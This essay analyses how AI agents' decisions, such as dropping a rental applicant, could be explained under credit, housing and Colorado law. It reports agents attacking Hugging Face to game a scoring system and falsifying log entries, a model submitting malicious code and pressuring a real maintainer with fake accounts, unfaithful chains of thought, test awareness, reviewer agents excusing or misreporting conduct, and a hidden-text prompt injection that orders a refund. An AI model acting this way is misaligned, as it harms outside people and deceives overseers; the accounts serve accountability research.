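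The experiment suggests that a list of factors can distract people from an incorrect entry while making them feel better informed. This is awkward for adverse-action notices, because a list seems like an obvious way to help people find mistakes in their records. The experiment also shows why asking people whether they liked an explanation is a poor test of whether it helped them.

The experiment may not predict how people respond when they are refused themselves. A real applicant knows how long she has lived at her address and has a strong incentive to check. But she may also be upset, busy or unable to read the letter easily, and correcting a record takes more work than answering a question online.

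Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, found that earlier research had not clearly connected the information in an explanation to what people then do. They interviewed nine doctors and five teachers and catalogued 60 actions the interviewees would take based on 12 kinds of information. Many actions would take place away from the computer, such as phoning a pharmacist or speaking to a colleague. Others were mental, such as trusting the system more.

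Doctors and teachers use AI recommendations to make decisions about other people, so we can learn little about rejected borrowers from their answers. But the researchers' method would work well for notices. A lender would write down what it expects people to do after reading "number of recent inquiries", then check whether they do it. If most only conclude that they should stop applying for loans, the reason may have taught them something without prompting anyone to check for an inquiry they never authorised.

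None of these studies followed people who had received a real adverse-action notice, so they did not measure the most important results: how many recipients understand their notice, how many correct an error because of it, and whether they are more likely to get credit later. Congress had anecdotes about lenders who gave their reasons and received a useful correction, but anecdotes cannot show how often this happens. The FinRegLab study only changed numbers in a model, so it cannot show what applicants would do.

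To learn whether a notice helps applicants get approved later, a lender would have to send different versions to similar applicants at random and compare the results. Counting later approvals alone would not be enough, because some people's finances improve regardless of the notice they receive. In 2019, the CFPB revised a policy that could give lenders legal protection while they tested new disclosures, specifically including adverse-action notices.

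## Can an agent's own account or its records show why it acted?

A lender can rerun an application through its model and get the same score, but an AI agent may act differently each time it attempts the same task, which makes its reasons harder to establish afterwards.

Suppose the property manager wants to know why her letting agent emailed one woman last, leaving the woman only a few hours to reply. The manager could look at four kinds of evidence, which disagree in this invented case.

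| Evidence | What the property manager finds |
|---|---|
| Action log: the record of what the agent read and did | The agent opened the woman's public profile, which mentions two young children, and emailed eleven other people before her |
| Chain of thought: the text a reasoning model writes before it answers or acts | "Start with the applicants who look quickest to verify" |
| The agent's answer when she asks it the next day | "I wrote to people in the order their enquiries arrived" |
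| Replays of the task with one element changed | With the profile, the agent emailed the woman among the first six in 5 of 20 runs; without it, in 16 of 20 |

The log would disprove the agent's answer if the woman's enquiry was among the first to arrive. Only the replays suggest that the profile mattered, but they do not show whether the children or something else in it made the difference. A landlord who refuses someone for having children breaks the Fair Housing Act, so the property manager would need to find out whether the children were the reason.

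### What an action log can establish

A complete log shows what the agent did, in what order, and what information it had. This can rule out some explanations. If the agent never opened the woman's bank statements, it did not put her last because of them. But if it read forty documents, the log does not show which ones affected its choice.

A log is also less trustworthy if the agent can tamper with the system that produces it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an inquiry by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. In one, the agent appears to run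 a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST" because a different command ran. The falsifications they found were small, obvious trials, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity.

Agents also write some of the record themselves. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as temporary network diagnostics. Even a perfectly accurate log would preserve that false description.

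The right log can also be hard to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems, but missed a fourth because it had left out the set of transcripts that contained it. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

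### What a chain of thought adds

Two agents can behave identically for different reasons. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to anyone outside the exercise. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did. But in their chains of thought, GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mainly cited the harm or the limits of the task. If those accounts are accurate, GPT-5.5 might attack if doing so were easier.

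These accounts may be wrong, however. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how faithful chains of thought were in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average, so detail was not a sign of faithfulness.

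Both models are now old, and answering a quiz is much simpler than working as an agent. A model can easily use a hint without mentioning it, but carrying out a plan over several days without writing any of it down would be harder. Chains of thought may therefore reveal more of a model's reasons during long tasks than they do in quizzes.

The 2026 measurements on newer models are still not reassuring. Järviniemi and colleagues also recreated a real incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked an outsider. In the runs where models continued the attack, their chains of thought mentioned possible harm to real people or systems only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. These figures don't measure faithfulness, because a model that never mentioned harm might have ignored it or might have taken it into account without writing so. In the hint experiments, the researchers knew what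 had influenced the answer because they had put it there.

The 100 exercises, which were really tests of whether the models would stay within their instructions, raised a similar puzzle. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in its chain of thought in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards, it identified the purpose in 45% of its answers. It may have suspected a test without writing that in its chain of thought, or the question may have prompted the suspicion. Newer Anthropic models, including Opus 5.5, recognised the tests much more often, so the reasons they gave for holding back may not apply outside a test.

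A chain of thought can also mislead the software that checks it. After another incident, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 was doing, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

### How METR inferred a motive

The attack on Hugging Face would be hard to understand from the log alone. Each agent's task was to break into a piece of software and submit a code as proof. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, but they had found another way to get the code. Even so, about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

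METR found the explanation in the agents' reasoning and in their messages to each other. The agents assumed that the scoring system would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained by the wrong method, so they looked for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI had no such check, but a record of the agents' actions alone would not have revealed their mistaken assumption.

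The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. To study motives, they selected the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and had an AI system label every motive it found in each agent's reasoning.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
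| Information about the scoring system, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several motives. The AI system chose the scoring system as the main motive for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%, though METR thought these two were often hard to tell apart. A lender has the same difficulty deciding which of several factors were the principal reasons.

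The researchers did not have time to check the labels in detail. The AI system they relied on, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Its summary of the falsely described code change did not make the agent's deception clear. When the researchers asked for a second review, it excused the first agent's conduct partly because other agents had approved it.

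Still, evidence beyond the labels supports the main conclusion. The agents told each other that they wanted to understand the scoring system, and some sacrificed their own chances of completing their tasks to learn more about it. They were also open about their misconduct in their reasoning. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Many wanted to falsify the record of their actions, but they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought. If developers began rewarding models for acceptable-looking reasoning, that reasoning could reveal less to investigators.

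The researchers could not question or replay the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also did not investigate how its training had led to this behaviour. A transcript cannot show whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct. METR wants future inquiries to examine this, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

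The inquiry took six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of AI services, which is more than anyone would spend to find out why a woman lost a flat.

### What an agent answers when someone asks

The incident that AISI recreated also took place in July 2026, when Mythos 5 was taking a cybersecurity test with internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. It acted outside the test's limits in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

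In its records, Mythos 5 called the maintainer a "persona", as if he were a character in the exercise. In August, AISI was still uncertain how far the model had recognised that it was targeting real people, according to AISI's first report, as quoted by the blogger Simon Willison.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore put Mythos 5 back in the same situation and asked whether the maintainer was real. It often answered that he was simulated, citing details such as a project file for an AI coding assistant and an invitation to contribute on the maintainer's profile. Both are common in real projects. In some answers, it cited dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although it was 2026. In others, it argued that a proper exercise would never require an attack on a real person, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise.

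Many of the details in these answers were true, but those details were not good evidence that the maintainer was simulated. Every justification that the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that would have excused the attack. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured whatever conclusions let the model finish its task. Their evidence for that cause is indirect, because they did not know how Anthropic had trained the model.

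The reports agents write when they finish a task can be unreliable too. One of the AI agents that analysed the Hugging Face transcripts for METR reported several imaginary differences between two sets of transcripts.

Omissions are harder for a reader to notice. Another of those agents missed a large amount of data when it made an early version of a chart, and the researchers did not realise for some time. If the letting agent could not open an applicant's payslip, it might report only that it had no proof of her income, and the property manager would think she had not sent any.

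### What a replay can establish

An investigator can test an agent's explanation by rerunning the task with one element changed, much as a lender can remove a factor from an application to see whether its model still refuses the applicant. AISI used this method with Mythos 5.

When an agent works on a long task, software periodically summarizes its earlier work so that it can continue. Järviniemi and colleagues used the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the internet was real and that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied the results of its actions, so nothing it did could affect the outside world. They ran the task 25 times at each of nine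 levels of added information and, at each level, also asked the model separately about the situation.

After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test. It still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs.

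An explicit ban therefore made a large difference, while telling the model that the maintainer was real made none. This is strong evidence against the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked the information to tell that he was real. It is weaker evidence about what the model concluded during the attack, because an investigator can control what a model reads but not what it infers. As Mythos 5 continued with the task, it increasingly answered that he was simulated, regardless of what it had read in the summary.

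Five other models also continued the attack in circumstances where they answered that it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

Replays have several other limits:

- **They show a tendency, not the cause of one event.** In the letting example, the agent emailed the woman early in a quarter of the runs that included her profile. The property manager can conclude that the profile usually counted against her, but not that it certainly did so on that day.
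- **The agent may notice that the situation is artificial.** In the 100 simulated exercises, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the replays for this reason.
- **Someone has to guess what to change.** The property manager would not test the profile unless she already suspected it. A single change can also miss a cause when another would have been enough, as in the earlier bankruptcy example.
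- **Someone has to keep the materials.** A replay requires the same version of the model, its instructions and a copy of everything it read, including websites that may since have changed.

The woman who lost the flat has none of these materials and could not run a replay herself.

### Agents built to explain themselves

Some agents store their reasons in a form that people can read. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) studies belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents that choose actions from an explicit tree of goals and plans. His example is an agent that can get free coffee from a kitchen with a staff card, better coffee from a colleague's office, or expensive coffee from a shop.

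Suppose the agent fetches its own staff card and someone asks why. A program searches the tree and finds six factors, including that the colleague was out and that the agent ranked kitchen coffee above shop coffee. A contrastive question, such as "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", narrows the answer. The program removes the factors that the two options share, leaving two, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

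*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) explains a system that schedules nurses. The system has 20 rules, each with a penalty for breaking it, and looks for the schedule with the lowest total penalty. When someone asks why a nurse called Howard did not get the day shift on February 8, the program gives him that shift, works out a new schedule and checks which penalties appear. It then explains that another nurse, Yanni, would have had to work nights against her preference.

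This replay has a clear result because the penalties show what would have gone wrong. But the explanation can still be inaccurate. The program states that "all possible schedules" with Howard on the day shift would break a rule, although it stopped searching after five seconds and used the best schedule it had found. It adds a note that other schedules might break different rules, but the note leaves out the possibility that a schedule the program hadn't found would break none.

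These methods do not transfer directly to agents based on language models, which have no separate list of goals, preferences and penalties that determines each action. The property manager can write a rule such as "contact people in the order they enquired", but the model treats it as more text to interpret and may not follow it. If she asks for a tree of its goals and plans, the model can write one, but the tree would be another post-hoc explanation. She could make it contact someone else first and see what changes, as the nurse program does, but without penalties she could not tell which changes had mattered.

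Even a faithful explanation may not help much. Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred contrastive explanations and trusted the system more after reading them. But giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse. Merhout and Inclezan asked only 12 people about their explanations. Nine understood the one about Howard immediately, but five wanted more information.

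### People misreport their reasons too

Loan officers can also be wrong about why they did something, so it may seem unfair to expect more of agents. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none mentioned its position, and almost all denied that it could have affected them. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice, and many explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

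These experiments give good reason not to dismiss an agent's account simply because it might be wrong, but little reason to accept it without checking. Regulation B does not let a loan officer give whatever reason comes to mind. When Terry Fischl sued GMAC, he could question its employees under oath and compare their testimony with the letter. The CFPB likewise did not accept the reasons Citibank's employees had given.

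The comparison with people is also weaker for the AISI findings than for the hint experiments. Someone choosing between identical stockings has no good reason to remember why they chose a pair, and nothing depends on their explanation. Mythos 5 could correctly answer that an attack would harm a real person and still carry it out. People act against their stated judgement too, but a loan officer who does so can lose her job or face a lawsuit. If a company uses thousands of copies of one model, all of them may give the same false justification, whereas loan officers are more likely to make different mistakes.

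Agents are easier to investigate than people in one respect. An investigator who has kept the model and its records can have an agent decide the same case again, with no memory of the earlier decision, as many times as the budget allows. Fair-housing groups can send a landlord two similar applicants who differ in race, but they cannot make him forget the first applicant before he decides on the second.

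## Which of an agent's steps would need explaining, and who would owe the explanation?

Most of the laws described so far require an explanation for a decision or an adverse action, but an agent can cause someone to lose a flat without recording either.

In an invented case set in Denver in March 2027, when Colorado's new act should be in force, a property manager tells an agent to rent out an apartment, turn away anyone with a screening score below 600, and get proof of income from the rest. Ruth Brandt is one of the applicants.

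| When | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | Ordered a screening report on Ms Brandt, who scored 612, a pass |
| Monday, 10:00 | Emailed her to ask for pay slips by 10:00 on Tuesday |
| Tuesday, 10:00 | Marked her file "inactive" |
| Tuesday, 17:00 | Received her pay slips, 31 hours after asking, and stored them unread |
| Wednesday, 9:00 | Let the flat to another applicant |

The property manager chose the cut-off of 600, but the agent chose the 24-hour deadline. The agent's email did not warn Ms Brandt what would happen if she missed the deadline, and the agent never told her that it had refused her.

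### Whether she was refused

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers actions on a rental application that are adverse to the applicant's interests, so the lack of a formal refusal probably wouldn't matter. But the action must also be based on a consumer report, and Ms Brandt passed the only check that used hers. In *Safeco*, the Supreme Court asked whether the result would have been different without the report. By that standard, the property manager seems to owe her no notice.

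The answer could change if the score affected a later step. Suppose the agent asks for pay slips only from people who score below 650. With a score of 660, Ms Brandt would never have faced the deadline. But *Safeco* compares her treatment with what would have happened if the agent had ignored the report, not with the treatment of someone who scored better. If the agent asks everyone without a score for pay slips, the report made no difference and the property manager owes her no notice. She should get one if the agent asks none of them, because the report then contributed to her losing the flat. The property manager might have to rerun the task without the report to find out, and has little reason to do so.

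Sending the notice just in case would not help Ms Brandt much. It would prompt her to check a report she had passed, and would not mention the deadline.

Regulation B does not apply to rentals, but its rules on missing documents are a useful comparison. Under these rules, a lender's labels matter little. The CFPB lets a lender describe a refusal in any words. It excuses the lender from sending a notice about a withdrawn application only if the applicant *expressly* withdrew, so a lender could not treat an application as withdrawn by marking it "inactive".

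A lender that asked for pay slips by telephone and got no answer would have had to follow up in writing. The agent asked in writing but left out the warning that a lender's written request must contain. The 24-hour deadline may or may not have been reasonable, since some people can download a pay slip in a minute and others have to ask their employer for one.

One more sentence in the email would have supplied the warning, but Ms Brandt might still never have received an explanation, because a lender owes none to an applicant who misses the deadline in a proper request. An agent that worded its requests correctly could therefore drop many applicants without giving them reasons. Their protection would depend almost entirely on what counts as a reasonable deadline.

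Colorado's act fits the case best. It defines a consequential decision to include any "decision, determination, or action" about someone's access to housing. Marking the file inactive is an action, so nobody has to identify when the agent decided to refuse Ms Brandt. The change ended her chance of getting the flat, so the property manager would have a weak objection in arguing that an adverse outcome must be "a decision" and that the agent only changed a file's status. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* includes a similar example, a notice to someone "removed from an employment applicant pool" because of incomplete information.

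The act's exclusion for scheduling and workflow management would not cover setting deadlines and sorting files here, because those steps determined Ms Brandt's access to the flat.

The position is less clear if the property manager chooses the tenant herself from the active files, because she could argue that the agent only organised the paperwork. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) would presume material influence if three conditions are met: the software's output concerns the applicant and does something such as classify her or narrow the options; the decision-maker reviews that output, or sees only information that it has screened; and the decision is consistent with it. Marking Ms Brandt's file inactive seems to meet all three. But the October interim draft may be narrower. Its presumption applies to output that the decision-maker reviewed, according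 to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). If the final rules do not mention screening, a landlord might avoid the presumption by never looking at the inactive files.

She might also rely on the interim draft's allowance for consistently applied cut-offs. The minimum score of 600 would probably qualify. The deadline would be harder to defend, because the agent chose it during the task and may have given other applicants longer.

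California's rules are less likely to help. They cover only the "provision or denial" of housing, as Zweifel-Keegan points out, so the property manager could argue that she never denied Ms Brandt anything. They also exempt a business with less than about $28 million in annual revenue unless it deals heavily in personal data.

In the European Union, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions would probably apply if no human looked at Ms Brandt's file. In the *SCHUFA* case, the Court of Justice accepted that a credit score could be a decision, so marking a file inactive should not be too informal to count. Losing one flat may not affect someone as seriously as the rule requires, though it might in a city with few vacancies.

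If the property manager chose the tenant from the active files, she could argue that the decision was not solely automated. The better view is that no human chose to drop Ms Brandt, even though the manager chose the successful applicant. In either case, Ms Brandt would have to ask for an explanation, and she may assume she lost to a stronger applicant.

### A step, the trajectory or the outcome

An explanation could cover a single step, the whole trajectory or only the outcome.

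| What it covers | What Ms Brandt would receive | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| A single step | "Your pay slips arrived after the deadline" | She would not learn that the agent chose the deadline, or that the flat was still free when they arrived |
| The outcome | "We let the flat to another applicant" | Every unsuccessful applicant could get the same letter |
| The whole trajectory | Every message, search and change to a file over three days | She would have to find the few relevant lines herself, and would see other applicants' details |

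A single step is the easiest to explain, but the company can choose one that puts the blame on the applicant. A list of steps leaves out what the agent failed to do. For example, the agent could have reopened the file when the pay slips arrived, 16 hours before it let the flat, but the log has no entry for this failure.

Ms Brandt needs an explanation that starts with the outcome and works back to the point where she dropped out of consideration. Similarly, when a lender combines a score with human review, Regulation B requires the reasons to come from the part that the applicant failed. Ms Brandt passed the score but dropped out over her documents, so the explanation should include that she missed a deadline, that software had set it, and that nobody considered her pay slips when they came. It can leave out the steps that made no difference to her.

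It should not state that she would otherwise have got the flat. With a 48-hour deadline she would have remained a candidate, but the property manager or her agent might still have preferred the other applicant.

This approach is straightforward here because the agent changed the status of her file. In the earlier case of the woman whom the agent emailed last, it had put her at a disadvantage before it dropped her. Explaining that outcome would require comparing her treatment with a successful applicant's and finding where the two began to differ.

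The property manager instructed the agent, so she needs to know about individual steps, but not necessarily the ones that mattered to Ms Brandt. The manager needs to know where the agent filled a gap in her instructions, but she does not need it to explain the minimum score, which she set herself. A short message on Monday, such as "I plan to give applicants 24 hours to send documents", would have let her change the deadline before anyone missed it. She would want that message even if every applicant replied on time.

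Regulators and courts need the full record of the agent's steps, and often the records for many other applicants, because they have to check the shorter explanations. Ms Brandt's letter could be completely accurate and still omit that the agent usually gave people three days. If the agent gave less time to applicants with foreign surnames, probably only a comparison of the full records would reveal it.

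### The company that uses the agent

The deployer, here the property manager's company, is the obvious party to owe Ms Brandt an explanation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline tried to avoid responsibility for its software.

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. But the airline did not accept applications after travel, as stated on a page the chatbot had linked to. When Moffatt claimed the difference, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

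The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a false statement that a customer relied on. It would help Ms Brandt if the agent had told her on Tuesday evening that she was still under consideration, and she had turned down another flat as a result. It would not give her a right to know why the agent dropped her.

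Colorado's act applies the same principle more widely. Under the act, using automated technology for a consequential decision "does not excuse, justify, or provide a defense to" any legal obligation. So the property manager could not avoid a duty to explain by pointing out that the agent had chosen the deadline.

### The developer and the vendor

The developer may know why its agent tends to choose short deadlines, but it probably doesn't know what instructions the property manager gave or what happened to Ms Brandt. Colorado therefore requires the deployer to write to her, and requires the developer to give the deployer the information reasonably necessary for the letter.

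Sometimes no developer will owe that information, because the maker of a general-purpose AI assistant may be exempt if it never offered the assistant for housing decisions. If the property manager configured the assistant to let flats, the act could treat her as its developer, but it exempts her if she uses the assistant only internally. She would then owe Ms Brandt an explanation even though no one would have to give her the information she needed to write it.

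She might instead pay a vendor to run the agent. The Colorado Department of Law acknowledged in its notice that the act does not explicitly address this arrangement. The department asked who should be responsible if a staffing agency runs the software and an employer relies on the output, particularly when only the agency deals with applicants.

In one of the department's examples, a claims administrator uses software to reject a home insurance claim, and the insurer that hired the administrator must send the notice. The same rule would make sense for rentals, with the property manager sending the notice when a vendor runs the software. Ms Brandt knows whose flat she applied for, and the property manager can require the vendor to keep records and hand them over. If the duty belonged only to whoever ran the software, a company could avoid it by hiring a vendor.

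### People with personal agents

Some instructing parties will be private individuals, such as a man who uses the agent on his phone to let his spare room. The notice duty in the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to "any person", so he would owe a notice if he rejected someone because of a screening report. Colorado's act covers only people "doing business in Colorado", and whether letting one room counts as doing business is arguable.

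He would be even less able than the property manager to investigate his agent. He could realistically meet a duty to explain its actions only if the developer built the explanation into the product.

Suppose Ms Brandt also had a personal agent, which received the request on Monday but waited until Tuesday afternoon for her permission to send the pay slips. The property manager could fully explain her own agent's conduct and still not know why the pay slips were late. Ms Brandt would have to ask her own agent or its developer. Adverse-action law would not entitle her to an explanation of the delay, because her agent did not refuse her anything. A human agent generally has a legal duty to tell the person they act for what that person would want to know, but software does not, so she would depend on her contract with the developer and any applicable consumer law.

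### Several companies' agents

Agents can also cause a bad outcome together even when each has followed its instructions. Suppose the property manager's agent sent its request through a letting platform at 10:00 on Monday. The platform's agent held the message for seven hours to check for a scam. Ms Brandt's agent then took the 24 hours that the message appeared to allow, so the pay slips arrived 31 hours after the request was sent and missed the deadline.

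The closest existing rule is Regulation B's provision on notices sent through third parties. It lets several lenders refuse an applicant in one letter, which must name them all and match any reasons to the right lender. The provision also generally protects a lender that gave the sender accurate information on time.

This rule would work well if Ms Brandt had applied for four flats through the platform and four landlords had separately turned her down. She would get one letter instead of four and could see what each landlord had objected to.

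It would work badly for the seven-hour delay. The property manager would say that the pay slips were late, and the platform would say that it had delivered the request after a routine check. Both statements would be true, and both companies could have supplied accurate information on time. But Ms Brandt would have to put the two statements together herself to see that the deadline had started before she received the request.

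The third-party rule assumes that each company can explain its own decision separately. When the outcome depends on how their agents interacted, one company has to collect the records and give a single account. The best choice is usually the company that could have granted the person's request, since it may also be able to correct any mistake. It would need a legal or contractual right to the other companies' records. Otherwise, it would have to guess what their agents had done.

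### How legal scholars would assign responsibility

Legal scholars disagree about how well existing ideas of responsibility suit AI agents. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025) that humans are responsible for what their agents do and that agents should not have legal personhood. They also think the ways software systems already interact offer good means of controlling agents. On this view, the property manager's company should answer for the deadline and could have prevented the problem by configuring the agent properly.

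Noam Kolt is more doubtful about control in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). He compares AI agents with human agents, whose employers rely on incentives, monitoring and the threat of enforcement. He warns that these methods may not work when an agent acts very quickly, at large scale and for reasons that people cannot interpret. He therefore argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activities visible and to establish who is liable.

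Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose a larger change in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents, and they want developers to design agents for high-stakes uses, such as government, to refuse to break the law even when instructed to. If the law required landlords to warn applicants before dropping them, an agent designed this way would have warned Ms Brandt even if the property manager had told it not to.

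Desai and Riedl are the most convincing on who should owe the explanation, because an affected person needs someone she can identify, complain to and, if necessary, sue. But Kolt's concern remains, since the property manager can be fully responsible for the agent and still not know why it chose 24 hours. Giving the agent its own legal duties might prevent some failures, but it could not replace the company's duty to explain, because the agent cannot pay damages and someone else would still have to check its account of what it did.

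## Which standards could be made to work for agents?

Most of the standards in credit law and the newer state rules could apply to agents with modest changes in wording. Providing the evidence is harder, because a company that uses an agent has to reconstruct the reasons for a decision from what the agent did, while a lender with a scorecard can read them off a table of points.

### Instruction, source and permission

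Darapaneni and colleagues set out what an explanation of an action should cover: the instruction behind it, the sources the agent relied on, the permission that let it act, and whether anyone can reverse it. Ruth Brandt lost her chance of the Denver flat when the agent marked her file inactive at 10:00 on Tuesday. A record of that step might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Property manager: get proof of income from applicants who pass the screening. Nothing about deadlines |
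| Source | The inbox at 10:00 on Tuesday, with no reply from Ms Brandt |
| Permission | May change the status of applications |
| Reversible | Yes, until someone else takes the flat |

The first entry is the most revealing because the property manager never mentioned a deadline, which means the agent must have supplied it. The third shows why instruction and permission need separate entries, since the agent had permission to close files but nobody had asked it to close this one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and surveys of software practitioners, recommends the same separation. It found that people care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it and whether they can work out afterwards what happened.

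An instruction can also come from an unauthorised source. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine an Indian government office where one agent reads complaints, a second drafts replies and a third can issue refunds. A citizen's scanned attachment contains hidden text ordering a refund of 5,000 rupees. The first agent summarises the text, the second treats the summary as part of the file, and the third receives a request to pay that seems to come from the office. If every message carried a label showing where its instruction originated, the record would show that the order came from the attachment.

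Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are only as reliable as the software that applies them. None of these entries would explain why the agent chose 24 hours rather than 48.

### Two notices for Ms Brandt

Under Regulation B, a lender's reasons must accurately describe the factors it considered. For an agent, that would mean naming the step at which the person dropped out and the fact that triggered it. Suppose the property manager asks the agent to write to Ms Brandt, and it drafts this (both notices here omit the standard text about her rights):

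> We are unable to offer you the flat. The principal reason is your tenant-screening score of 612.

The draft looks respectable. It is short and specific, it discloses the score, and landlords turn people down over scores all the time. But the reason is false. An accurate notice would be closer to this:

> We cannot offer you the flat. We stopped considering your application because we did not have your pay slips by 10:00 on Tuesday, March 9. An AI agent working for us chose that deadline, which was 24 hours after it asked you for them, and did not warn you what would happen if you missed it. Your pay slips arrived at 17:00 that day, while the flat was still available, but nobody read them. Your screening score met our minimum and did not count against you.

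The log is strong evidence against the first notice. The minimum score was 600 and Ms Brandt had 612. The agent then asked for her pay slips, which it did only for people who had passed, and closed her file the moment the deadline expired.

The score could still have mattered indirectly, if the agent gave her only 24 hours because she had barely passed. To check, the property manager could replay the task from just after the screening report, with the pay slips always arriving 31 hours after the agent's request. Her invented results are:

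| What she changed | Runs in which the file was still active when the pay slips arrived |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 of 20 |
| Score raised from 612 to 720 | 2 of 20 |
| Deadline fixed at 48 hours | 20 of 20 |

A much better score made no real difference, whereas a longer deadline kept Ms Brandt under consideration every time. If the agent offered her the flat in only 8 of the 20 runs with the longer deadline, the second notice correctly gives the reason she dropped out without suggesting that she would otherwise have got the flat. The replays also keep her reply time the same whatever the deadline, but given 48 hours, she might have waited until Wednesday.

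The property manager could catch many false reasons without replaying anything. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) proposes checking agents' actions before they take effect. An agent may summarise its decision in prose, but separate software compares the facts that matter with authoritative records. The same approach would suit notices. The agent could draft the letter, and ordinary software could fill in the score, the minimum and the times from the log. The software would also reject any draft that gave a passed check as the reason for a refusal.

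This works for facts that have an entry in the log. If the agent dropped someone because her email seemed evasive, the log would have no entry to compare with that reason, and replays would be the only test. Replays can show that the email made a difference, but "evasive" would still be the agent's own description of what was wrong with it.

### Internal policies and complicated systems

A lender may not cite only its "internal standards or policies". The equivalent explanation from an agent would be "your application became inactive" or "our assistant prioritised other applicants". Both might be true of Ms Brandt, but neither gives her anything to dispute. The company should have to state the criterion the agent applied and whether a person or the agent chose it. The log should contain the criterion, and the property manager's instructions would show who chose it.

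A company could still fall back on a label such as "application documents", which is accurate but covers everything from a missing pay slip to a suspected forgery. The Colorado Department of Law might accept that label, since its August draft allows reasons as broad as "health condition information".

However, the draft would not accept complexity as an excuse. The standard would probably affect agents mainly by changing how companies set them up. The property manager may never find out why a language model tends to set a 24-hour deadline, but she doesn't need to if she fixes the deadline at three days in ordinary software and leaves the agent to write the emails. Before relying on the agent for anything less predictable, she could sample applicants it had dropped in trials, write down the reason for each, and replay the cases to see how many of those reasons were confirmed.

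This standard is hardest on companies that check their explanations. A careful company would discover that it couldn't explain some refusals and would stop using the agent for those decisions, while a careless one would send the first plausible reason and appear to comply. Regulators therefore need to ask sometimes for the evidence behind a notice, even when nobody has complained.

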